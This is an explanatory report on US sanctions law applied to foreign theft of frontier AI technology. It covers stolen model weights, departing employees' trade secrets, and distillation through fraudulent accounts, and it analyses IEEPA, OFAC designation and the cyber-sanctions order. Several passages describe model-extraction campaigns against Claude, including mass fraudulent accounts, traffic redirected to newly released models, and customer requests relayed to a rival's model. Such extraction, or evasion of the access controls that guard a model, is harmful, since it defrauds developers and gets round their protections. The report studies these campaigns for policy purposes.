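# Sanctions Authorities Against the Misappropriation of Advanced AI Technology

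## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what is a sanction?

Economic sanctions are a government's restrictions on dealings with a foreign person, company or state, usually meant to change the target's conduct or make it costly. The United States has used them against weapons programmes, terrorist groups, drug traffickers and hackers. In 2026, officials and lawmakers in Washington considered using them against foreign companies that misappropriate AI technology, which means taking or using another developer's protected technology without the right to do so. The complaints come from American developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies they have named are Chinese. In April the White House promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors to account for large-scale copying of American models. Uren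 (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a cybersecurity newsletter, mocked this as a commitment to explore measures without taking any.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists four things worth taking from an AI developer: the trained model and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make it. (Helen Toner leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member.) How something is taken matters as much as what is taken, because lawmakers wrote most of the relevant statutes with a particular kind of theft in mind. Three cases cover most of the possibilities: a hacker steals a model's weights (case A), an employee takes trade secrets (case B), or a rival copies a model's abilities by questioning it through fraudulent accounts (case C).

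### Case A: stolen weights

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. According to Toner, the file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to smuggle out. A thief gets the model's full abilities without the research team, the months of work, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and can modify the model at will. Developers therefore generally treat the weights as the most important thing they have to protect.

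In the standard case, hackers acting for a foreign company or government break into the developer's network and copy the file. This is legally the clearest of the three cases because it involves an illegal entry, a secret the owner took trouble to guard, and an unauthorized exact copy. It is also the least documented. Toner lists several thefts from AI companies and their suppliers, but none of frontier weights. The closest are a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communication channels, in which the attacker took information about how the company develops its technology, and an April 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data to leading US developers.

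### Case B: secrets that leave with an employee

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In AI development, it may be the design of a model, the order of steps in a training run, or a chip layout. Some of the most valuable secrets are short: Toner says that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change jobs, including to other countries.

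It is easier to prove that someone took files than that they took knowledge in their memory. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main US criminal statute on trade-secret theft. Ding had taken large volumes of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the chips that Google designs for AI work. Ding lived in California, where police could arrest him. They usually cannot act against a foreign company that receives such material, so in case B the natural target of a sanction is the recipient abroad.

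### Case C: distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, and the leading US developers forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing model.

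In the standard case, a rival lab obtains access through accounts opened under false pretences and sends the model a huge number of requests aimed at the abilities it wants, such as coding or step-by-step reasoning. It then trains its own model on the answers. The lab never holds the original model's weights. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy an entire model, but it lets a developer shorten or skip parts of its own training, above all the costly production of good training data. Whether this is legally theft is an open question.

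Three developers' complaints came to light in February 2026, and they differ more than later retellings suggest. On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek, the Chinese lab behind the R1 model, of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The report gives no count of accounts or requests. On the same day Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a rise in "model extraction attacks", including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The bills in Congress also use the term "model extraction attacks", which means querying a closed model against its owner's rules to copy its abilities. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world and did not single out Chinese labs, but Toner and Uren both count its disclosure among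 the accusations against Chinese firms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the most detailed account. It attributed to three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs were breaking its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about one per cent. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

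A larger accusation followed. In a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figure for Alibaba again and added campaigns by six other Chinese labs. These are the company's counts for 2026:

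| Disclosed | Lab | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
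| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. But unless Anthropic also revised its earlier count, more than 120 million of the exchanges took place after 5 June, many of them presumably after the press had reported the accusation.

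Labs can also collect a rival model's answers without writing the questions themselves. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed the answers off as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the labs, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a buyer may gain the same benefit without opening any fraudulent accounts, which matters for any sanction that depends on who took the material.

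The counts also measure traffic, and nobody outside the labs knows how much the student models learned from it. The US government takes the strongest view of distillation's importance. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US electronic-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI), called distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. Toner, testifying in April, thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary reason Chinese labs stay close behind American ones, and warned against policy that assumes Chinese progress rests only on theft. The agencies had access to more evidence, but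 their chronology is imprecise in places. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025, which Anthropic did not release until the end of that September. Anthropic, which is the complainant but also the party best placed to test this, says its own research found that distillation brings large gains from fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected.

China's commerce ministry called the US distillation allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as common practice among developers everywhere, including US companies, and promised to retaliate if Washington acted on the allegations.

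### How a sanction works, step by step

The advisory did not restrict the six companies, which could bank, buy and sell as before. A sanction does restrict such activities, and it needs a legal basis. A US president can freeze a company's property only if a statute grants the power. Most American sanctions programmes rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), under which the president declares a national emergency and then signs an executive order describing the conduct that can lead to sanctions. Congress can also pass a separate law that specifies the conduct and the penalties.

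The next step is a finding, in which officials assemble evidence and decide that a particular person or company meets the criteria in the order or statute. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does most of this work. The finding is an administrative decision, made without a judge or jury, and the target normally learns of it only when it is made public. In case C, the evidence would probably start with the victim's own records. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns to specific labs "with high confidence", based partly on account data and partly on information from other companies that had seen the same actors.

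A designation officially names the target. Blocking sanctions, the most severe kind, apply once OFAC adds that name to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List). Every "US person" must then freeze any of the target's property that it holds and stop dealing with the target. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. Unlike confiscation, freezing leaves the target owning the property but unable to move it.

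Banks are usually the first to act, because they automatically check customers and payments against the SDN List. A US bank that finds a match must put the funds into a blocked account and report them to OFAC. Dollar payments between two foreign companies usually pass through a bank in the United States, so a blocked company loses most of its dollar business, even with customers that have no other connection to the country. American suppliers, including cloud providers, chip sellers, software vendors and law firms, must also stop serving the target unless the rules make an exception. Because OFAC can fine companies even for accidental violations, many refuse business that the law would allow. Foreign banks often do the same to protect their access to dollars.

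Some dealings can continue under a licence. A general licence lets everyone carry out a type of transaction, such as winding up existing contracts within a few weeks, while a specific licence permits a transaction that one applicant has requested. If Treasury blocked a company as widely held as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, it would almost certainly have to issue a general licence so that American investors could sell.

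Removal from the list is the last step, and the most important one for a sanction meant to change behaviour. A target can ask OFAC to remove it by arguing that the finding was wrong or that circumstances have changed, and the government can also lift a designation as part of a settlement. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in favour of escalating sanctions, urges Washington to state the terms for removal in advance, such as verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent-account networks.

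Under menu-based sanctions, the statute lists measures and the president chooses among them, so the penalty may stop short of a full freeze (blocking). The example closest to AI is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which concerns significant theft of US trade secrets. The president must impose at least five of the act's twelve measures on a company that meets its test, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS.

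### Who else a designation reaches

A company under sanctions can try to keep operating through a subsidiary. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence firm Kharon showing that Chinese technology companies on a US trade blacklist set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. OFAC addresses this with its 50 percent rule. If one or more blocked persons together own at least half of a company, directly or indirectly, that company's property is also blocked, even if the company is not on any list. For example, if one blocked lab owns 30 percent of a cloud business and another owns 20 percent, the cloud business is blocked. If the second stake were 19 percent, it would not be, even if the labs chose its whole board, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. The rule also does not block a parent company when its subsidiary is blocked.

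Derivative designation can reach parties that the 50 percent rule does not cover. Most sanctions orders allow OFAC to designate anyone who gives material support to a sanctioned target, acts for it, or is owned or controlled by it. Unlike the 50 percent rule, which applies automatically, each derivative designation requires a new finding and a new listing. Just Security proposes holding this power in reserve for use against non-US cloud providers and the operators of offshore computing clusters that serve a sanctioned lab. It would treat executives and the resellers who ran the fraudulent accounts as direct participants, whom OFAC could designate in their own right.

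Secondary sanctions are penalties on non-US persons for dealing with a sanctioned target. A cloud company in Singapore that has no American staff, owners or payments has no general duty to obey a US freeze. The US government can still threaten to cut it off from American banks, or to block it too, if it keeps serving the sanctioned customer. A derivative designation of a foreign supplier has much the same effect, so people often use the two terms loosely. Allied governments tend to dislike secondary sanctions because they apply US policy to trade that is lawful where it takes place.

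### Export controls, prosecutions and civil suits

Governments and victims have tools besides sanctions, and each acts on something different. An export control restricts the flow of particular goods, software or technology to a destination or, in the case of the Commerce Department's Entity List, to a named party. It can keep chips from a lab but does not freeze the lab's bank accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A prosecution aims to punish a person and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil suit, the victim asks a court for damages or an order to stop, for example on the ground that the defendant broke the victim's terms of service.

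American courts can seldom punish defendants who stay abroad or make them pay. A federal criminal trial cannot normally begin unless the accused is present. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens, so an indictment of an engineer in Hangzhou mostly limits where that engineer can travel. A civil plaintiff must first show that the American court has jurisdiction over the foreign company. If the company never appears, the plaintiff may win by default but be unable to collect, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments.

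A sanction avoids these obstacles because it binds banks and suppliers within American reach, so the target need never appear in court. Its effect therefore depends on how much the target has at stake within that reach. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter, according to Uren, that Alibaba is listed in New York, does business in the United States and answers to American investors. A privately held lab that raises its money in yuan and sells mainly to Chinese customers has far less for OFAC to freeze.

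## What do emergency economic powers let a president do about AI theft?

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to limit presidents' use of emergency economic powers. For sixty years, presidents had relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in 1933. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than four decades. Congress responded with two statutes, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares an emergency and how it ends, while IEEPA governs what the president may do about foreign property and trade during one.

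### Declaring an emergency

Before using any IEEPA power, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, economy or foreign policy. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The act defines neither "emergency" nor "unusual and extraordinary", so in practice the president decides whether a threat qualifies. In the 2026 tariff litigation, the government argued that courts could not review that decision, and the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that point.

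AI theft would fit these words fairly easily. Harm to the economy is enough, so a president would not have to show that copied models reach the Chinese military, although any president would probably want to. The threat is clearly foreign when hackers abroad steal weights (case A) or a Chinese lab is behind the fraudulent accounts (case C). It is less clearly foreign when an employee copies files in California (case B), but it still comes in substantial part from abroad if a foreign company recruited the employee or is waiting for the files.

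A president may use the powers only against the threat named in the declaration, and a new threat needs a new declaration. Some existing emergencies come close to covering AI theft, though. One, declared in August 2023, concerns the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), a notice published that August, renewed it. A president who wanted to avoid a new declaration could argue that copying American models is one way these countries make such progress.

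The formalities are light. The president publishes the declaration, sends it to Congress and names the statutes it invokes. IEEPA adds a duty to consult Congress beforehand where possible, to explain the reasons at once, and to report at least every six months. None of this involves a vote. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which is usually a page long. Even that step can slip: the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. (The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute at New York University.)

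Ending an emergency against the president's will is much harder than Congress intended. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional, and Congress later substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency at the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress can still end an emergency if the president signs the resolution, as President Biden did in April 2023 to end the COVID-19 emergency.

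Emergencies therefore accumulate. In a September 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 declared under IEEPA, of which 46 were still in force. The Brennan Center's list, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows two more, over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba. *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) reports another on 26 August, over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, which brings the total declared to about 80. The oldest, which President Carter declared in November 1979 over the hostages in Tehran, is still in force.

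### What the president may do, and to whose property

IEEPA's core provision lets the president investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost any dealing in property, and block property during an investigation. These powers apply only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property, and either the property or the person dealing in it is subject to US jurisdiction.

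Against an AI lab, "prohibit" is the most important verb, because it covers both a full freeze and a narrower ban on supplying one service. Under "investigate", officials could require cloud companies to hand over records of who rents their chips. The power to block during an investigation would let OFAC freeze a lab's American accounts while it was still gathering evidence. Under "nullify" and "void", OFAC could undo a transfer that the lab made to a sister company to escape the freeze.

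OFAC reads the requirement of a foreign interest very broadly. It covers "any interest whatsoever, direct or indirect", as Boyle (2021) explains in *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers*, a Brennan Center report on the act. Property includes contracts of every kind, intangible assets and rights that may arise only in the future. A foreign lab with no money in the United States still has an interest in its contract with an American cloud provider. If a shell company in Delaware rents the chips on the lab's behalf, the lab's indirect interest is enough. But the act does not cover an American start-up that distils Claude for its own use with no foreign party involved.

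IEEPA lets the president confiscate foreign property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. OFAC could freeze a lab's dollars for decades but could not use the act to give them to Anthropic or OpenAI as compensation. Congress also exempted personal communications, most humanitarian donations, travel, and information or informational materials from the president's powers under the act. The last exemption could cover a model whose weights anyone can download.

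Designation affects the target, but the legal penalties fall on people who deal with it, as Boyle notes. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or an inflation-adjusted sum, whichever is greater. Treasury set that sum at $377,700 in January 2025. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a company that sold a blocked lab $50 million of computing time could face a $100 million penalty even if it did not know who the customer was. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Since 2024 the government has had ten years to bring a civil or criminal case.

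### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and responded with tariffs that included a duty of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. The government argued that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute gave him this authority. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

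Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax, including through tariffs. IEEPA's list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties, although Congress uses such words whenever it delegates the power to impose them. The government could not identify a statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

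The government also made an argument that matters for sanctions. It said that a president who may ban imports altogether may also take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. The Court disagreed because tariffs, though they may be less drastic than a ban, raise revenue, which makes the power to impose them different in kind from the other powers in the act.

Six justices joined this reading of the text. Only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to show that Congress clearly granted it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

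The president's authority to block assets remains strong after the case. Unlike tariffs, blocking has a basis in the text of IEEPA, which expressly allows the president to prohibit transfers and withdrawals of foreign property. The majority also treated sanctions as the normal use of the act. It described each of the act's nine verbs as an action a president might take in sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and cited a 1995 order against people who threatened the Middle East peace process. These statements were part of the majority's reasoning, not a holding about blocking. But in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court had already upheld President Carter's use of IEEPA to void legal claims on frozen Iranian assets and order the assets transferred.

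A challenger could still argue that a new kind of AI sanction is an extraordinary use of the act. The three justices who applied the major questions doctrine refused to exempt emergency statutes from it, and they gave weight to the lack of precedent for the tariffs. But those tariffs reached every trading partner, and the government itself said trillions of dollars were at stake. A ban on dealings with half a dozen named companies resembles what presidents have done under IEEPA for decades. Under the ruling, however, a president who wanted Chinese labs to pay for what they took could not use IEEPA to put a levy on their sales to American customers, at least if the money went to the Treasury.

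### An order written for AI theft

No president appears to have issued such an order by September 2026. The Brennan Center's list contains no emergency over AI theft up to late June. On 21 July, International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States could sanction China over the "theft" of American models, which suggests that no programme was yet in place. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named six labs without sanctioning any of them. The administration's June order on advanced AI instead sets up voluntary security oversight of frontier models and makes prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime a priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

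A Just Security article gives the fullest public outline of a sanctions order, which is the middle stage of a phased plan. Under the plan, the president would declare an emergency over foreign misappropriation of US frontier AI capabilities. The proposal is mainly about distillation, but that wording is broad enough to cover stolen weights and trade secrets too. To support a claim of danger to national security, the president could point to military use. The article cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

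Next come the triggers, which describe the conduct that exposes a company to designation. Orders of this type usually let the Treasury block anyone it finds responsible for, complicit in or engaged in the conduct. To cover all three cases, a drafter could list:

- obtaining the weights of a frontier model without its owner's permission;
- obtaining or using trade secrets about how such a model works or how its developer trained it;
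- using fraudulent accounts or other deception to collect a model's outputs on a large scale, in order to train a competing model;
- knowingly receiving or using material that someone else obtained in one of these ways.

The main advantage of a new order is that the president can choose its wording. Just Security considers the 2022 trade-secret law a less secure basis for sanctions because OFAC would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are a trade secret. A new order would avoid that question, and officials would not have to fit distillation into an order written for hackers.

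The third trigger would be the hardest to draft. If it covered every breach of a developer's terms of service, a university group in Seoul that trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could be sanctioned. Deception and scale are sensible limits, but if the rule set a precise number of exchanges, labs would know how far they could go and could divide the work among affiliates to stay below it. The fourth trigger covers buyers of second-hand transcripts, such as SenseTime. The word "knowingly" matters there because a buyer of mixed training data may not know where all of it came from.

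The order would also need derivative clauses to reach a target's supporters, who, according to Just Security, include people who divert American AI chips to a designated lab. In many orders, however, the support clause covers only support for a person whose property is already blocked. If the government began with milder measures and blocked no lab, that clause would not reach the labs' supporters. A drafter could avoid this by making support for the misappropriation itself a ground for designation, as the cyber-sanctions order does.

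### Stopping short of a freeze

Just Security's main intermediate measure would bar American cloud companies from renting named labs the computing power to train AI models. The labs' property would not be frozen, and other business with them could continue. The proposal would apply the ban to labs already on the Entity List, because listing alone does not stop a lab from using chips that stay in someone else's data centre.

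IEEPA allows this kind of partial ban because a cloud contract with a foreign lab is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the president may prohibit dealings in it. President Obama used the act this way after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, banning Americans from lending money to major Russian banks and from helping Russia develop its Arctic and shale oil, according to *How to Reform IEEPA* (2019) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The August 2026 grid order is a more recent example. Willrich reports that it authorises the energy secretary to prohibit transactions in equipment from suppliers considered a security risk, and to impose conditions on equipment already installed.

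The ban would be harder to apply than to draft, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and a cloud provider may see only how heavily a client uses them. The order would need either a threshold, such as a quantity of computing per month, or a duty on providers to find out what large foreign clients are doing. It would also need to cover providers' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, for example, is not usually a US person, so a lab could otherwise rent the same chips from the same corporate group.

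The ban would leave other sources of compute open. Just Security reports that Chinese labs have used cloud providers in third countries and physically carried training data to clusters in Southeast Asia, and that a senior US official believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. A lab that already trains this way would lose little. The ban would most hurt labs that have built their operations around an American provider, but labs do not publish how much they depend on one.

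A president could add a ban on supplying the labs with access to American models. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve China, but a ban would turn a breach of contract into a sanctions violation for any American reseller who gave a banned lab access. Developers could also violate the order without knowing it, for example if a banned lab reached Anthropic's Claude through a fake account. OFAC would probably be lenient towards a victim that had tried to keep the lab out, but developers might still hesitate to publish how many exchanges they had missed.

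### Is it an emergency?

Critics of IEEPA would see an AI order as another routine use of emergency powers. The House committee that reported the bill in 1977 wrote that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief". Boyle calls IEEPA "a routine foreign policy tool" and counts it as the sole or main authority for 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared by June 2021. A New York Times analysis, which the research blog beSpacific reposted as *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, found that presidents declared about seven emergencies of all kinds per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025. Trump then declared ten within months.

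CNAS made a similar complaint in 2019, after Trump said he could order American companies to look for alternatives to China. CNAS objected because it thought IEEPA "almost certainly" gave him that power. Presidents of both parties had steadily expanded their use of the act from hostile governments to drug cartels, terrorists, hackers and election interference, and CNAS considered reform overdue. Boyle adds that targets have few protections, because OFAC need not hold a hearing and courts defer heavily to its decisions.

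Defenders reply that Congress has accepted all this and often asked for it. Casey and colleagues note that Congress has directed presidents many times to use IEEPA powers to impose sanctions, and that until 2023 it had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency. According to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, some scholars regard the act as a useful way for presidents to carry out the will of Congress quickly. Congress's failure to end emergencies is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because *Chadha* made ending them so hard. The sanctions laws are better evidence, since Congress chose to pass them.

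The main argument for using emergency powers against AI theft is speed, since a president can sign an order in a day and a bill can take years. But American developers made their accusations in February 2026, and rivals will keep trying to copy the best models as long as they benefit from it, which makes distillation look like one of the "normal ongoing problems" that the 1977 committee wanted to keep out of emergency law. A court is unlikely to strike down an order for that reason. The more practical drawback is that any president could let the order lapse, or revoke it in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing, without asking Congress or the companies whose models it was meant to protect.

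## What does the existing cyber-sanctions order already cover?

OFAC could block a Chinese AI lab without a new emergency or a new order if the lab's conduct fits Executive Order 13694. President Obama signed this cyber-sanctions order on 1 April 2015 in response to malicious computer activity from abroad. The national emergency it declared is still in force, as shown by a notice of 24 March 2026 listed in the editors' notes to the order in the Federal Register (2015). Obama, Biden and Trump have all amended the order, so descriptions based on the original text are out of date.

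### How the wording has changed

The 2015 order let the Treasury block the property of people responsible for several kinds of harm. Most involved damage, such as harming the computers behind a power grid or knocking a network offline. The theft clause matters most for AI. It covered significant misappropriation of money, "economic resources", trade secrets or personal data for commercial advantage or private gain.

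In December 2016, after Russian hackers had interfered in the presidential election, Obama added a clause on election interference and an annex of people to block immediately (Federal Register, 2017). Neither this change nor a January 2021 order under the same emergency, which dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies, altered the theft clause.

President Biden changed it substantially four days before leaving office. The new text, in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), is easier to apply to AI in almost every respect:

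| Element | 2015 text | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the United States | a "significant threat" | a "threat" |
| Scale of the theft | "significant" misappropriation | any misappropriation |
| Business information covered | trade secrets | intellectual property and proprietary or confidential business information |
| Receiving or using stolen material | trade secrets only | everything in the theft clause, including economic resources |

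Biden also added three grounds for designation. The first two are ransomware and gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorised access to computers in the United States or belonging to its allies. The third covers current and former senior executives and board members of a company that has engaged in the listed conduct, even if the company itself is not blocked.

President Trump kept all this in June 2025 but limited it to foreigners by changing "any person" to "any foreign person" (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service (2025) found no earlier case of cyber sanctions on a domestic person, so the change appears to match existing practice. But it limits whom OFAC can sanction for AI theft. OFAC's rules treat anyone in the United States as a US person, so OFAC could not use the order against a Chinese engineer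 working in California or an American reseller who runs fake accounts for a foreign lab. It could not designate the lab's Delaware subsidiary either, though the 50 percent rule would freeze the subsidiary's property if OFAC blocked the lab.

Dropping the word "significant" may have a limited effect because IEEPA powers extend only to the declared threat. The 2015 declaration concerns the growing "prevalence and severity" of malicious activity, so a company blocked over a trivial theft could argue that its case falls outside that emergency.

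### Stolen weights

The theft clause fits case A, in which hackers abroad copy a model's weights, better than it fits any other kind of AI theft. OFAC must show that the activity was cyber-enabled, came from abroad, threatened the United States and involved misappropriation for gain.

The requirement that the activity be cyber-enabled is easy to meet. OFAC's regulations, published in the Federal Register (2022), define a cyber-enabled activity as any act "primarily accomplished through or facilitated by computers or other electronic devices". Foreign origin is also easy to show, because it is enough that people abroad directed the activity. Hacking directed from Shanghai meets this requirement even if it runs through rented servers in Virginia.

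The threat must be to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, so a loss to Anthropic alone is not enough. The order sets no minimum financial loss. If hackers stole the weights of a frontier model, officials could point to the model's military uses, or to the money and time the theft saved a foreign rival. Officials would find it harder to make the case for an old model that had lost most of its value.

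Model weights that a company keeps on guarded servers are proprietary information on any ordinary reading, and copying them through a break-in is misappropriation. The order also covers attempts, which is useful because copying several terabytes takes time, and a security team may stop the transfer before the thief has a working model.

The theft clause requires a motive of commercial advantage or private gain, so it may not cover an intelligence service that wants the weights only for its own use. OFAC could instead use the unauthorised-access clause, which does not depend on motive, but it would have to show a significant threat, because Biden kept the word "significant" in that clause.

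### Companies that did no hacking

A separate clause covers companies that receive or use what someone else stole. Suppose state hackers take a model's weights and give them to a commercial lab, which builds a product on them. To designate the lab, OFAC must show that the lab received or used the weights outside the United States, that the thief obtained them by cyber-enabled means, that the lab knew someone had misappropriated them, and that the theft threatened the United States. OFAC need not show that the lab planned, paid for or knew in advance about the break-in. Because the lab is a commercial entity, OFAC also need not show that it sought an advantage.

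The receipt-or-use clause also helps with case B, the employee who leaves with secrets. Linwei Ding was in California when he copied Google's files, so the theft clause would apply only if someone abroad had directed him. Under the receipt-or-use clause, only the use has to take place abroad, and uploading files to a personal account counts as cyber-enabled under OFAC's definition. The clause would probably not cover an employee who carried the same knowledge to Beijing in memory.

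Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. The order does not define "knowing" and, unlike some sanctions statutes, does not include a "should have known" standard. A lab that received a competitor's weights could hardly claim ignorance. SenseTime's purchase of transcripts from data vendors is harder to judge. Public accusations make ignorance less plausible, but they do not prove that a buyer knew where a particular dataset came from.

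The scope of "use" is also unclear. Running stolen weights is certainly use. Selling a new model trained on the stolen model's answers might be, especially since Biden added the words "directly or indirectly". If so, a cloud company in Europe that hosted the new model could risk sanctions too. OFAC does not appear to have applied the clause that broadly, or to have blocked any Chinese AI lab under it.

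### How the Treasury has used the order

For more than a year after Obama signed the order, the Treasury named nobody under it. During that time, in September 2015, China and the United States reached an understanding on commercial hacking. In June 2016, Martin and Inserra (2016) complained in *Loading…. Obama's Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused* that the government had spent about $760,000 on the programme in its first six months without applying it. The first targets, in December 2016, were Russian intelligence agencies and officers, mostly over election interference, and two Russian criminals who had stolen money and personal data.

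Chinese targets came later. The main listings up to mid-2025 were:

| Date | Target | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong | laundering cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers |
| March 2024 | Wuhan XRZ and two hackers | state hacking of critical infrastructure |
| May 2024 | Wang Yunhe and associates | running a network of infected home computers that fraudsters used to hide their location |
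| December 2024 | Sichuan Silence and Guan Tianfeng | breaking into firewalls around the world |
| January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group | supporting state hackers |
| January 2025 | Yin Kecheng and Sichuan Juxinhe | breaches of the Treasury and of telecoms companies |
| March 2025 | Zhou Shuai and Shanghai Heiying | selling stolen data |

The Treasury called Wuhan XRZ, which is typical of the companies, a front for China's Ministry of State Security, according to Northeast Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure*. OFAC will also block a listed Chinese company, as it did with Integrity Technology, whose shares trade in Shanghai. But none of these targets was a large commercial business accused of building its products on stolen American technology. Zhou, a data broker, is the closest, but he sold stolen data to others.

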